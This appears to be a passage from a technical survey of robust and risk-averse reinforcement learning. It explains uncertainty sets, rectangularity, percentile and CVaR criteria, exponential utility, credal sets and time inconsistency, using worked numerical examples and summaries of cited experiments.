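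The form of the set also determines which unobserved accidents the adversary can include in its model. After 100 observations without an accident, the rule above still allows an accident probability of up to about 2%. Nilim and El Ghaoui also consider sets with p and f exchanged in the formula. If f were the observed frequencies, such a set would exclude any p that gives an unobserved outcome a positive probability, because the divergence would be infinite. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore require a reference distribution without zeros, and the choice of that distribution determines how much weight the agent gives to unseen accidents.

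In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) draw many models from a posterior and average them. For each state and action, they then measure how far each draw lies from the average and make the set of plausible models just large enough to contain the required share of draws.

That share has to be very high because the guarantee requires all the sets to contain the truth at the same time. With 100 state-action pairs and an overall confidence of 95%, a simple way to ensure this is to build each set at 99.95% confidence. Under the likelihood rule, this lowers the value in the example from 7.1 to 6.5, even though the data about that action are the same. Behzadian and colleagues consider the approach impractical when there are many states and actions.

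They also show that a set's volume matters less than its width in the direction in which the next states' values differ. If two next states are both worth 5, moving probability between them doesn't change the expected value, so the set can be wide in that direction without lowering the guaranteed return. Their method therefore limits errors tightly for next states with extreme values and loosely for the others, then adjusts the set's size to restore the confidence level. In their experiments, this gave significantly better guaranteed returns than earlier ways of building the sets.

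### Separate choices in each state

The Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is valid only if the adversary's separate choices always combine into a transition function in the uncertainty set. Sets with this property are called rectangular, because a rectangle contains every combination of an allowed x and an allowed y.

The strictest version, (s,a)-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state-action pair. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied a weaker version, s-rectangularity, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions within a state may be linked. Planning remains tractable, but the best policy may have to be randomized.

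An example from Grand-Clément shows why. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Each leads either to a good state with a reward of 1 or to a bad state with a reward of 0, and then back to the start. The first action reaches the good state with an unknown probability p, and the second with probability 1 − p. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always reached the good state would collect a total discounted reward of 4.74.

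If the adversary chooses separately for each action, it makes both lead to the bad state, and the worst-case return is 0. If one p governs both actions, an agent that picks between them with equal probability reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. Its return is then 2.37. An agent that always picks the same action still gets 0 in the worst case.

Now suppose the agent knows that p is either 0 or 1. It can try an action once, see where it leads and choose correctly from then on. If it makes its first choice at random, its worst-case return is 4.29. But this requires a policy with memory, which a Bellman equation that gives each state a single value cannot represent. If the set also contains the values between 0 and 1, memory no longer helps, because the adversary can choose p = 1/2, which makes the actions equally good.

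For general uncertainty sets, even computing the worst-case return of one given policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Grand-Clément proves this with a network of points joined by one-way links. The agent has no decisions to make and receives a reward only at its starting point, so the adversary chooses transitions that keep it away from there for as long as possible. These choices are linked because the transition probabilities into each point must add up to 1. The agent takes longest to get back if it visits every other point once on the way. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether the network has such a tour, and determining that is a classic hard problem.

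### Why rectangular sets exaggerate danger

Rectangularity makes planning possible by adding models that the agent may know to be false. Suppose the agent receives a reward of θ at step one and 1 − θ at step two, where θ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The total is always 1. A rectangular adversary can set θ to 0 at step one and to 1 at step two, which makes the worst case 0, even though no single value of θ produces that total. The penalty of Depeweg and colleagues has a similar fault, since it adds up the disagreement at each step even when the total is certain.

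Rectangular sets make the worst case too pessimistic even when no parameter links the states. Suppose an episode passes through 100 different states in a fixed order and gives a reward of 10, 5 or 0 in each. The agent has separate data for each state, again with counts of 70, 20 and 10, so the predicted total is 800. Because the estimation errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the standard error of the total is only 3.3. With sets built for 95% joint confidence, however, the adversary lowers the expected reward by about 1.5 in every state, and the worst case is about 650, some 45 standard errors below the prediction.

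The problem is smaller when a shared parameter has the same effect everywhere. If more friction is harmful in every state, an adversary that chooses friction separately for each state will always pick the highest plausible value, which is also the worst single value. So the rectangular worst case can be accurate for a robot that may be heavier than expected, but far too low for a long process with many separately estimated steps.

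### Sets that link the states

Giving the adversary a single error budget for all states can reduce the exaggeration. In the 100-state episode, limiting the sum of the divergences instead of each one separately raises the worst-case total from about 650 to about 746, at the same 95% joint confidence. This is still far below any likely total, because the adversary can use the whole budget on errors that lower the total, while real errors go in all directions.

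Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets that bound a norm of the transition errors across states. Each such set is a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the error budget among states and actions. They use this structure to compute the worst case for a given policy. They describe their algorithms as the first to do this for non-rectangular problems and report that they clearly outperform brute-force search. The method avoids the hardness result for this class of sets, but it evaluates policies and does not by itself find the best one.

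*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) evaluates policies by their long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. A single mistake does not change this average, so in the two-action problem with p equal to 0 or 1, an agent that learns from its first try does as well as one that knew p from the start. However, a Bellman-type equation typically does not hold for linked sets, and policies that ignore the past may not be optimal.

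A general solution that keeps the Bellman equation is unlikely. Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that guarantees the convenient properties of robust planning. In his example of what goes wrong without it, one unknown parameter affects two states, and its worst value is high for one state and low for the other. An agent that starts in the second state should always take the first action there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should choose at random between its two actions in the second state, because no single parameter value is worst for both states. The best action in a state therefore depends on where the agent might have started, but a Bellman equation computes it only from what can happen after that state.

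Using a short list of models, such as an ensemble, removes part of the difficulty. The agent can simulate a policy in each model and take the lowest average return, which preserves every link between states. It then has to search for a good policy without the Bellman equation, for example by adjusting the policy step by step.

### How probable the worst model is

In the example with three policies, the uncertainty set contains the good and the bad model. The worst expected returns are 10 for A, −6 for B and 12 for C, so the agent chooses C, or A if C is unavailable.

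Planning for the worst case also avoids the main fault of the standard deviation penalty. It scores the gamble that returns either 10 or 110 as 10, the same as a sure 10, so the agent never prefers the sure 10. But it also gives the agent no reason to prefer the gamble, however large the higher return is. Like the penalty on disagreement alone, it doesn't account for C's bad episodes, because it uses the average within each model. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) replaces that average with CVaR, which accounts for bad luck within a model as well as the choice of a bad model.

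A more serious objection is that the score does not depend on how probable the bad model is. B scores −6 whether that probability is 0.1 or one in a million, as long as the model is in the set. The probability matters only when the agent decides which models to include. At a confidence level of 95%, the set must contain both models. At 90%, the good model is enough on its own, so B's score rises from −6 to 14 and B goes from the worst policy to the best.

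Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use several confidence levels at once. They take nested uncertainty sets, each with a probability that it contains the true model. These probabilities rule out many distributions over models, and the agent maximises its expected return under the worst of those that remain.

For a given policy, this worst distribution is easy to describe. Let the sets be 𝒫₁, 𝒫₂ and so on up to 𝒫_k, from the smallest to the largest, with confidence levels λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ … ≤ λ_k = 1. The adversary puts as much probability as it can on the worst models in the larger sets, so the policy's score is

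λ₁ W₁ + (λ₂ − λ₁) W₂ + … + (λ_k − λ_{k−1}) W_k,

where W_i is the policy's worst expected return in 𝒫_i. Each level of confidence contributes in proportion, so the score changes gradually when a level changes.

In the example, let the smaller set contain only the good model, with confidence at least q, and let the larger set contain both models. B then scores 14q − 6(1 − q) = 20q − 6. This is the plain worst case of −6 at q = 0, and it rises to 12 at q = 0.9. The agent prefers B to A when q is above 0.8, and it needs only a lower bound on the good model's probability to make this choice.

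*Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the idea to a much more general class of distribution sets than Xu and Mannor covered, and shows that an efficient solution still exists under mild conditions. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (2020) uses sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The problem with θ remains in both extensions if the adversary still chooses separately in each state, because it can make θ low at step one and high at step two by choosing distributions instead of single values.

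The distributionally robust score also protects against fewer risks than the plain worst case. It guards against errors in the probabilities assigned to the models, but not against the risk in a gamble whose probabilities are known. At q = 0.9, B and C both score 12, as they do under plain averaging.

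## Percentiles, tail averages and exponential utility over plausible models

A posterior gives the probability of each model, and an agent can use those probabilities without simply averaging over the models. For a given policy, V = E[R | M] is the expected return if model M is true. Since M is uncertain, V is uncertain too, and its spread is the policy's epistemic risk. Policy A has V = 10 under both models, and policy C has V = 12 under both. Policy B has V = 14 with probability 0.9 and V = −6 with probability 0.1.

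A percentile, a tail average or an exponential utility can turn this distribution into one score. V covers a whole episode, so a reward that is certain to arrive, but at an unknown step, adds no risk. The penalty of Depeweg and colleagues would count the uncertain timing as risk at every step.

### A return that the policy will probably reach

The percentile criterion scores a policy by the expected return that it reaches with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Delage and Mannor proposed it in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007) and developed it in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010). The agent solves

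maximise y over π and y, subject to P_M(E[R | π, M] ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P_M is the probability under the posterior and δ is the accepted probability that the policy's expected return falls short of y. Setting δ = 0 gives the worst case and δ = 0.5 the median, and Behzadian and colleagues describe a small value such as 0.05 as common in practice. The solution includes the number y as well as a policy. If y is too low, the people in charge can collect more data or try another approach before they deploy anything.

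One of Delage and Mannor's test problems was deciding when to repair a machine whose rate of wear is uncertain. A simplified version shows the effect of δ. Suppose a repair costs 3 and a breakdown costs 10, and the posterior for the probability of a breakdown before the next inspection has a mean of 0.2 and a 95th percentile of 0.4. Waiting has an average return of −2, so an agent that averages over models waits. An agent that uses the percentile objective with δ = 0.05 scores waiting at −4, so it repairs the machine.

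The reliability of the 95% guarantee depends on how accurate the posterior is. A frequentist version needs no prior. It requires that, whatever the real environment is, at least 95% of the datasets that environment could generate lead to a policy that reaches the promised return. Behzadian and colleagues warn that without a good prior this version may need too much data.

The difficulty of the optimisation depends on the form of the uncertainty. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) lists two cases from Delage and Mannor's work that have efficient solutions. In the first, the uncertain rewards follow a normal distribution, and in the second, the transition probabilities have independent Dirichlet priors, a standard family of distributions over probabilities.

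The case of normal rewards is easy to follow. If the transitions are known, a policy determines how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state. V is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these frequencies, so it is normal as well, and its 5% quantile is

y = E[V] − 1.64 SD(V).

The percentile criterion then amounts to a standard deviation penalty with a fixed weight. The score is a concave function of the frequencies, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

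Optimising a percentile is NP-hard when transitions are uncertain and the posterior is general. The main difficulty is that a single policy has to serve in every model, which Meraklı and Küçükyavuz note makes even the plain average over several models NP-hard to maximise. Exact methods use a mixed-integer program, in which yes-or-no variables encode the policy and continuous variables hold the state values in each model. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle and colleagues, 2021) reports that such methods had been limited to small problems. *Policy Based Branch and Bound* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) reuses the machine-repair problem to compare the mixed-integer program with a direct search over policies.

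Meraklı and Küçükyavuz apply the criterion to stocks of food and medicine during slow disasters such as droughts and wars. When the objective is a cost, y is the smallest budget that covers the expected total cost with the chosen probability. They leave the randomness within each model out of the risk measure. They consider this especially suitable when costs add up over many kinds of supplies. Chance variation then evens out, as it does for policy C over 100 episodes, while errors in the parameters remain the main source of variation.

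Larger problems need approximations, and Behzadian and colleagues use robust planning as one. A policy's worst-case return over an uncertainty set with confidence level 1 − δ is never higher than its percentile score, but it can be much lower. In the episode with 100 separately estimated states, the 5% quantile of the total is about 795, while the worst case is about 650 with rectangular sets and about 746 with a shared error budget.

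### What a percentile leaves out

At δ = 0.2, policy B scores 14, because V reaches 14 with probability 0.9. This is higher than C's 12 and A's 10, so the agent chooses B, as it would if it planned with the good model alone. For any δ below 0.1, B scores −6 and comes last.

At δ = 0.2, the size of B's loss under the bad model does not affect its quantile. If B returned −60 under that model, its average would be 6.6, and even a risk-neutral agent would prefer A, but B's 20% quantile would still be 14. A criterion meant to make the agent cautious can therefore lead it to accept a risk that a risk-neutral agent would reject.

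Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, object to percentiles partly for this reason and partly because the criterion ignores average performance. The gamble that returns either 10 or 110 has the same 5% quantile as a sure 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer the gamble.

Their last objection is that the percentile is not convex, which makes it hard to analyse and optimise. Non-convexity can also make the agent reject a sensible compromise. Suppose policy D returns −6 under one model with probability 0.04, policy E returns −6 under a different model with probability 0.04, and both otherwise return 14. The 5% quantile is 14 for each. An agent that picks one of them at random in every episode has an expected return of 4 under either of the two bad models, which together have probability 0.08. Its 5% quantile therefore drops to 4,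 even though mixing raises the worst expected return from −6 to 4.

### Averaging over the worst models

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of V over the worst fraction α of the posterior probability:

CVaR_α(V) = max over b of ( b − E[max(b − V, 0)] / α ).

The best b is the α-quantile. The formula subtracts the average shortfall below b, divided by α, so deeper losses lower the score. Policies D and E each have a CVaR of −2 at α = 0.05. Their random mixture has a CVaR of 4, so this time the agent prefers the mixture.

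For policy B, b = 14 is optimal whenever α is at least 0.1 and gives a score of 14 − 2/α. The score rises from −6 at α = 0.1 to 4 at α = 0.2 and reaches the average of 12 at α = 1. The agent prefers B to A only if α is above 0.5. C scores 12 at every α because its expected return is the same in both models. CVaR also satisfies monotonicity.

For small α, however, CVaR scores the gamble that returns either 10 or 110 at exactly 10, which again leaves its higher return out of the score. Lobo and colleagues therefore mix the tail average with the ordinary average in what they call the soft-robust objective:

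maximise over π: (1 − w) E[V] + w CVaR_α(V).

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. With α = 0.1, B scores 12(1 − w) − 6w = 12 − 18w, which falls below A's 10 when w exceeds 1/9.

Lobo and colleagues prove that this objective is also a worst case, taken over probabilities instead of models. An imaginary adversary may change the posterior, as long as each model's probability stays between 1 − w and 1 − w + w/α times its original value. Together, w and α therefore set how much error in the posterior the agent guards against. At w = 1/9 and α = 0.1, the upper limit is a factor of 2, so the adversary can raise the bad model's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, at which point B and A are equally good.

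The objective treats the real model as unknown but fixed for the whole episode. Earlier soft-robust methods average the transition probabilities and evaluate the policy in the averaged model, which turns B into C. Lobo and colleagues compare the two approaches by their post-decision surprise, which is the chosen policy's real expected return minus its predicted return. They prove that with a fixed model, the average surprise is zero when w = 0 and never negative when w is above 0.

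They checked this on a small problem with five states, three actions and 100 observations from a random policy. When the agent planned with the observed frequencies, its return was on average far below what it had predicted. Averaging the transition probabilities before planning reduced this gap slightly, and keeping the models separate removed it. The theorem assumes that the real model comes from the agent's prior. In the test, they drew the real model from a known prior, so the result doesn't show how much protection remains when the prior is wrong.

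Keeping the models separate makes the problem NP-hard, even with w = 0. Lobo and colleagues give an exact mixed-integer program for small problems and a robust-planning approximation (SRVI) for larger ones. The approximation is accurate if the policy visits much the same states under every plausible model and the models keep the same order from worst to best in every state. The second condition holds for friction that is harmful everywhere, but not for a parameter that helps in one state and harms in another.

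### Pests and tumours

Lobo and colleagues first simulated a pest-control problem with 51 infestation levels and five actions using increasingly potent pesticides. They fitted a population model to 300 transitions from one episode and drew 100 models from the posterior. The policy for the averaged model had the highest mean return but a significant probability of losing more than $5,000. A method that approximates the percentile criterion with uncertainty sets was safer, but it reduced the mean and still left a fat tail of losses. The soft-robust policies achieved better combinations of mean and tail return as w varied.

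However, these scores are averages over the posterior, not returns in the real environment. The simulated pests followed a logistic growth curve, which levels off, while the fitted model assumed exponential growth. This mismatch was a good opportunity to test how well the objective protects against a model of the wrong form, but the reported scores measure performance only in models that assume exponential growth.

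In the second experiment, the agent decided each month whether to give a simulated cancer patient chemotherapy. Lobo and colleagues trained each agent on 100 sampled models and tested it on 50 others, measuring tail return as the average over the worst tenth. With a suitable w, SRVI had better mean and tail returns than two earlier robust objectives combined with a standard deep-learning algorithm. A larger w raised the tail return and lowered the mean on the training models, as intended. This pattern did not quite hold on the test models, which Lobo and colleagues attribute to generalisation error.

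Small samples are a likely cause. The worst tenth of 100 models is ten models, and a policy can fit those ten without becoming safer in other bad cases. With the small ensembles that neural-network methods often use, the agent may miss the tail entirely. If it draws five models for policy B, all five are the good model with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and every measure of epistemic risk is then zero. Even with 100 draws, the agent has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a model whose probability is 1%.

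### Exponential utility

An agent can also weigh every model instead of singling out a tail. A utility function converts returns into a measure of how much the agent values them, and a concave one makes it averse to risk, since a loss then matters more than a gain of the same size. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply an exponential utility function to V. The resulting score, in units of return, is the certainty equivalent, the sure return that the agent values as highly as the gamble:

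CE(V) = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λV)],

where a larger λ means more aversion to risk. (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis write β for −λ and also consider agents that seek risk.)

For B with λ = 0.05, the expectation is 0.9e^(−0.7) + 0.1e^(0.3) = 0.582, which gives a certainty equivalent of about 10.8. With λ = 0.1, it is about 9.1. The agent switches from B to A when λ reaches roughly 0.075. As λ goes to infinity, the certainty equivalent approaches the worst case of −6.

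For small λ, the certainty equivalent is close to E[V] − (λ/2) Var(V), a variance penalty. The approximation is poor when the posterior has a long lower tail. At λ = 0.1, it gives B a score of 10.2, just above A's, although B's exact score is below A's. Unlike the variance penalty, the exact formula satisfies monotonicity, because exponential utility always increases with the return. At λ = 0.05, the exact score of the gamble that returns 10 or 110 is about 12.1, so the agent chooses it over a sure 10.

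A practical drawback is that λ depends on the unit of reward. If an engineer switches the reward from dollars to cents without changing λ, the agent becomes a hundred times as averse to risk. The fraction α in CVaR has no unit, so it can stay the same.

The following table shows how the criteria respond to a deeper loss. A scores 10 and C scores 12 in every row.

| Criterion | B | B if it returned −60 under the bad model |
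|---|---|---|
| Average | 12 | 6.6 |
| 20% quantile | 14 | 14 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 4 | −23 |
| Soft-robust, α = 0.1, w = 1/9 | 10 | −0.8 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 0.05 | 10.8 | −18.0 |

### Utility of the expected return, or of the return itself

All of this depends on where the agent applies the utility function U. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis distinguish two objectives:

- utility of the expected return given the model: E_M[ U(E[R | M]) ]
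- utility of the return itself: E_M[ E[U(R) | M] ]

With the utility of the expected return, C scores 12 and B scores 10.8 at λ = 0.05. With the utility of the return itself, both score 10.8, because B and C have the same distribution of returns in a single episode. This second objective responds to total risk, like the penalty on total standard deviation. It lowers B's score from 12 to 10.8 even though B has no randomness within either model, which contradicts Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's description of the objective as sensitive only to the environment's own randomness.

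The distinction is easy to lose in an implementation because any noise left in the average over roll-outs counts as risk, as it does with the penalty on disagreement. With λ = 0.1 and 25 roll-outs per model, C's score is about 11.9 instead of 12. With a single roll-out per model it is 9.1, because the agent then applies the utility to the return itself.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis give two algorithms. The first, for small problems, keeps a separate table of values for each model. In each state it picks the action with the highest average utility across the models, then updates every table assuming the agent takes that action. The second trains a neural-network policy by gradient, weighting each model's ordinary gradient by the model's probability times exp(−λV), so models in which the current policy does badly have more influence. For B at λ = 0.1, the bad model has a probability of 0.1 but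 gets 45% of the weight.

They tested the first algorithm on a grid world where the agent could fall, and they let the agent keep learning as it acted. Over about 100 runs, the cautious and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing only slightly in how often they fell. Risk-seeking agents explored too much and lost reward. Epistemic risk shrinks as the agent collects data, so the cautious objective helps little in a task that allows continued learning.

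The second test was an option-pricing problem with a continuous state and Gaussian-process beliefs. The agent that maximised CVaR and the agent with λ = 0.001 were both overly cautious, while those with λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 behaved much like a risk-neutral agent. The theory predicts the reverse, because the agent with λ = 0.001 should be the closest to risk-neutral. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the gradient estimates of this kind of algorithm are very noisy, and noise may explain the result better than the objective does. Neither experiment shows that exponential utility over models makes an agent safer.

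### Caution within a single estimated model

Much of the work on risk-averse reinforcement learning applies CVaR or a utility function to the return under one estimated model. An agent that does this with the most probable model, the good one, predicts that A always returns 10, B always returns 14 and C occasionally returns −6. At α = 0.1 their CVaR scores are 10, 14 and −6, so the agent chooses B. This avoids the risk of a −6 return under that model, but B is the only policy that fails if the model is wrong.

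Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, demonstrate the problem in a driving simulation. Their remedy is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the data. The set has no probabilities attached to its members, so the agent needs no prior, but it has to plan for the worst member. Löhr and colleagues combine this with caution about outcomes:

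maximise over π: min over q in 𝒬 of CVaR_α(R | π, q),

where 𝒬 is the credal set and CVaR now applies to the return itself. In practice, they optimise a lower bound on this score.

The car drives on a grid of 11 by 13 cells. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 40, and a crash gives −8 and ends the drive. The direct route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a crash probability of 0.1, so about 27% of drives crash. Its expected return is 20.4. A detour of 26 steps always returns 14. With α = 0.1, a cautious driver who knew these numbers would take the detour, because the worst tenth of direct drives are all crashes.

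The agents plan from a fixed dataset with 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell and between 1 and 50 of every hazard cell. For each cell, the credal set contains the crash probabilities under which the observations are at least 0.15 times as likely as under the best-fitting probability. In large samples this corresponds to a confidence level of about 95%. If a cell has produced no crash in k observations, its best-fitting crash probability is 0, while the upper limit of the set is 1 − 0.15^(1/k). This limit is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

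Löhr and colleagues generated 150 datasets for each number of observations and drove every planned route 1,000 times. The agent that maximised expected return under the best estimates crashed in 27% of drives and earned an average return of 19.1. The agent that maximised CVaR under the same estimates also drove into the hazard when the data contained too few crashes, because an estimated crash probability of 0 leaves no bad tail to avoid. The agent with credal sets never crashed.

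The gap lasted longer on a larger map, where each hazard cell had a crash probability of 0.012 and the direct route crossed twelve of them. The CVaR agent without credal sets took the shortcut with up to 67 observations per hazard cell. With 90 observations it still took it for 73% of the datasets, and it was safe only from 167 on. The agent with credal sets took the detour from the first observation.

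The comparison shows that CVaR under a single estimate gives no protection against a danger missing from the data. It provides weaker evidence that credal sets lead to good decisions, because the experiment has no case in which the shortcut is harmless. Under the small map's settings, the agent would take the shortcut only after roughly 80 crash-free observations of each hazard cell, and the data included at most 50. It would therefore have chosen the detour whatever the data contained. On that map, its caution reduced expected return by about 6 points out of 20.

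Löhr and colleagues also simulated a hospital triage problem in which blanket caution carries a high penalty. Sending a patient with sepsis home has a penalty of 20, while admitting a healthy patient to intensive care has a penalty of 8. Some septic patients have unusual symptoms, and the training data contained only about 6 of these 120 cases. Decisions based on the best estimate had an average penalty of 1.63 overall and 10.2 over the worst tenth. Using credal sets that widen where similar patients are rare raised the overall average to 1.97 but lowered the average over the worst tenth to 6.7.

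How the credal set was built mattered as much as having one. Sets based on disagreement within an ensemble of ten networks also reduced the worst costs, but they roughly tripled the average cost because nearly every patient went to intensive care. With 30 unusual cases in the training data instead of 6, this no longer happened, and the two kinds of set performed almost equally well.

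## Risk over many steps, and agents that learn as they act

The percentile, tail and utility criteria score a policy once, before the agent takes its first step. In a task with many steps, the agent can reassess its risk along the way, which can lead it to contradict its earlier calculations. Its observations can also change its belief about the model, and this learning can remove much of the risk.

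### One risk calculation or many

An agent can apply a risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode. Researchers call this static risk. If the agent applies the measure afresh at each step, they call it dynamic risk, which *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) writes as

ρ(r₀ + γρ(r₁ + γρ(r₂ + …))),

where ρ is the risk measure. The calculation starts at the end of the episode. At each step, ρ turns the distribution of what may follow into one number, and the step before uses that number in place of the distribution. If ρ is the ordinary average, static and dynamic risk agree. With CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, they can be far apart.

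In the earlier episode, each of 100 states gives a reward of 10, 5 or 0. If the probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are exactly right, the total reward averages 800. Its static CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 742, because high and low rewards mostly cancel out over the episode. The step-by-step CVaR is 0, because it adds up the CVaR of each state, and the worst tenth of outcomes in every state is a reward of 0.

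*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* describes step-by-step risk measures as short-sighted and hard to estimate. It notes that people usually care about the risk of the whole process, so finance and medicine mostly use static measures for evaluation.

### How an agent abandons its own plan

In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) use a small example to show a different flaw in static risk. In the first state, the agent can accept a sure loss of 4 or move on. Moving on returns 2 with probability 0.9 and leads to a second state with probability 0.1. In the second state, the agent can stop with a return of 0 or gamble for a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

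Let α be 0.1. If the agent plans to stop in the second state, the worst tenth of outcomes are all 0, so the plan's CVaR is 0. If it plans to gamble, the worst tenth consists of −2 with probability 0.01 and 1 with probability 0.09, which gives a CVaR of 0.7. The agent therefore plans to gamble. But if it reaches the second state and applies CVaR at the same α to the remaining outcomes, gambling scores −2 and stopping scores 0, so it stops.

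The agent abandons its plan even though it has learned nothing new about the probabilities. Its behaviour has a CVaR of 0 instead of the 0.7 it calculated, so its prediction was too optimistic despite an exact model.

This is time inconsistency. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023) gives the condition that the example violates. If two options are identical up to some later time, and one is at least as good as the other from then on, it must not rank lower when the two are compared at an earlier time. The inconsistency can also cost money. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) calculates that a static CVaR underestimates the capital needed by 6% in a two-period example of hedging a call option.

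The agent can avoid the conflict by continuing to evaluate risk from the first state. When it reaches the second state, it raises α from 0.1 to 1, because every outcome possible there is already among the worst tenth as seen from the start. It then compares averages and chooses the gamble, which has the better average of 0.7.

The agent can instead use the step-by-step formula and plan from the start to stop. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that only risk measures built step by step in this way are time-consistent.

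The step-by-step formula can make the agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan add to the second state a remote chance of losing 5. This loss requires three unlikely events in a row, with a joint probability of 0.001 from that state and 0.0001 from the start. At α = 0.1, the formula counts only the worst tenth of what follows at each step, so the −5 carries back in full to the first state. The agent then prefers the sure loss of 4.

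They also compare the approaches in a simulated grid with lava below it. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling into the lava. It can slip downwards on any move, and is twice as likely to slip when moving right. At α = 0.18, the agent that commits to its initial view heads right from every cell, even along the bottom row. The agent that reapplies static CVaR starts off to the right but turns back if it slips. The step-by-step agent goes left from the start. At much higher or lower values of α, the three behave more alike.

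### An adversary with a limited budget

CVaR can be read as protection against errors in the transition probabilities as well as against bad luck. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, prove that the CVaR of the total cost equals the highest expected cost that an adversary can cause by changing those probabilities within a budget. For returns, the theorem becomes

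CVaR_α(R) = min over (δ₁, …, δ_T) of E_δ[R], subject to δ₁δ₂…δ_T ≤ 1/α on every path.

At step t, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor δ_t. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, and the product of the factors along any path must not exceed 1/α. E_δ is the expectation under the changed probabilities.

In the two-step example, α = 0.1 gives the adversary a budget of 10. It uses all of it to raise the probability of the second state from 0.1 to 1. It cannot then change the gamble's odds, so the plan's CVaR is the gamble's average, 0.7. Under the step-by-step measure, the adversary gets a new budget of 10 at every step, so it can also make the −2 certain. Chow and colleagues cite a result by Osogami (2012) that step-by-step risk is equivalent to robust planning with a rectangular uncertainty set, which also lets the adversary choose the worst case at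 every step.

The theorem offers limited protection against model bias. Because the adversary can only multiply probabilities, a transition with an estimated probability of zero stays impossible. That is why the CVaR agent of Löhr and colleagues drove into the hazard when its data contained no crash. The adversary's budget also depends only on α, so it stays the same as data accumulate, whereas an uncertainty set built from counts shrinks.

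### The risk level as part of the state

To search for a good policy, Chow and colleagues add the current risk level y, a number between 0 and 1, to the state. In terms of rewards, their Bellman equation is

V(s, y) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over ξ of Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) ].

Here ξ(s′), the adversary's factor for the next state s′, must lie between 0 and 1/y. The risk level y starts at α and becomes yξ(s′) after each step. In the two-step example, the factor of 10 raises y from 0.1 to 1, the same change that kept the agent to its plan. Since y is continuous, the algorithm calculates values at selected levels and interpolates between them. A single run was supposed to give the best policy for every α and every starting state.

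Chow and colleagues tested the algorithm on a map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1, a collision cost 40, and the vehicle moved to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.05. After planning on this map, they shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times on the altered maps. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times, and the policy with α = 0.11 failed 5 times. On successful runs, the average cost with α = 0.11 was only 4% higher (18.9 against 18.1).

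This experiment directly tests planning with a wrong model, and the difference is large, but the theorem does not strictly cover it because a shifted obstacle can cause a crash in a cell that the model treats as free. The cautious policy probably succeeded because the margin it left for random moves was also enough to handle errors of one cell. The experiment doesn't show how the policy would perform with an obstacle far from any on the map.

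### The error in the decomposition

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed with a one-step example that this algorithm may not find the optimal policy, however finely the risk levels are spaced. Other researchers had built on the algorithm for eight years, believing that it would if the spacing was fine enough.

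An episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always returns 10. In state 1, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. With α = 0.5 and the sure 0, the worst half of outcomes is the episodes that start in state 1, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is −14. The best attainable CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm calculates 4.

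The error arises because the algorithm lets the agent see the adversary's choice through y and respond to it. In reality, the agent first commits to an action for state 1, and the adversary then uses its budget to lower that policy's value. In the algorithm, if the adversary makes state 1 certain, y rises to 1 there and the agent takes the gamble, which averages 40. If the adversary leaves the probabilities alone, the agent takes the sure 0. The adversary does best by raising the probability of state 1 to 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. At that probability, the algorithm rates the two actions in state 1 as equal, although one has a real CVaR of 0 and the other −14.

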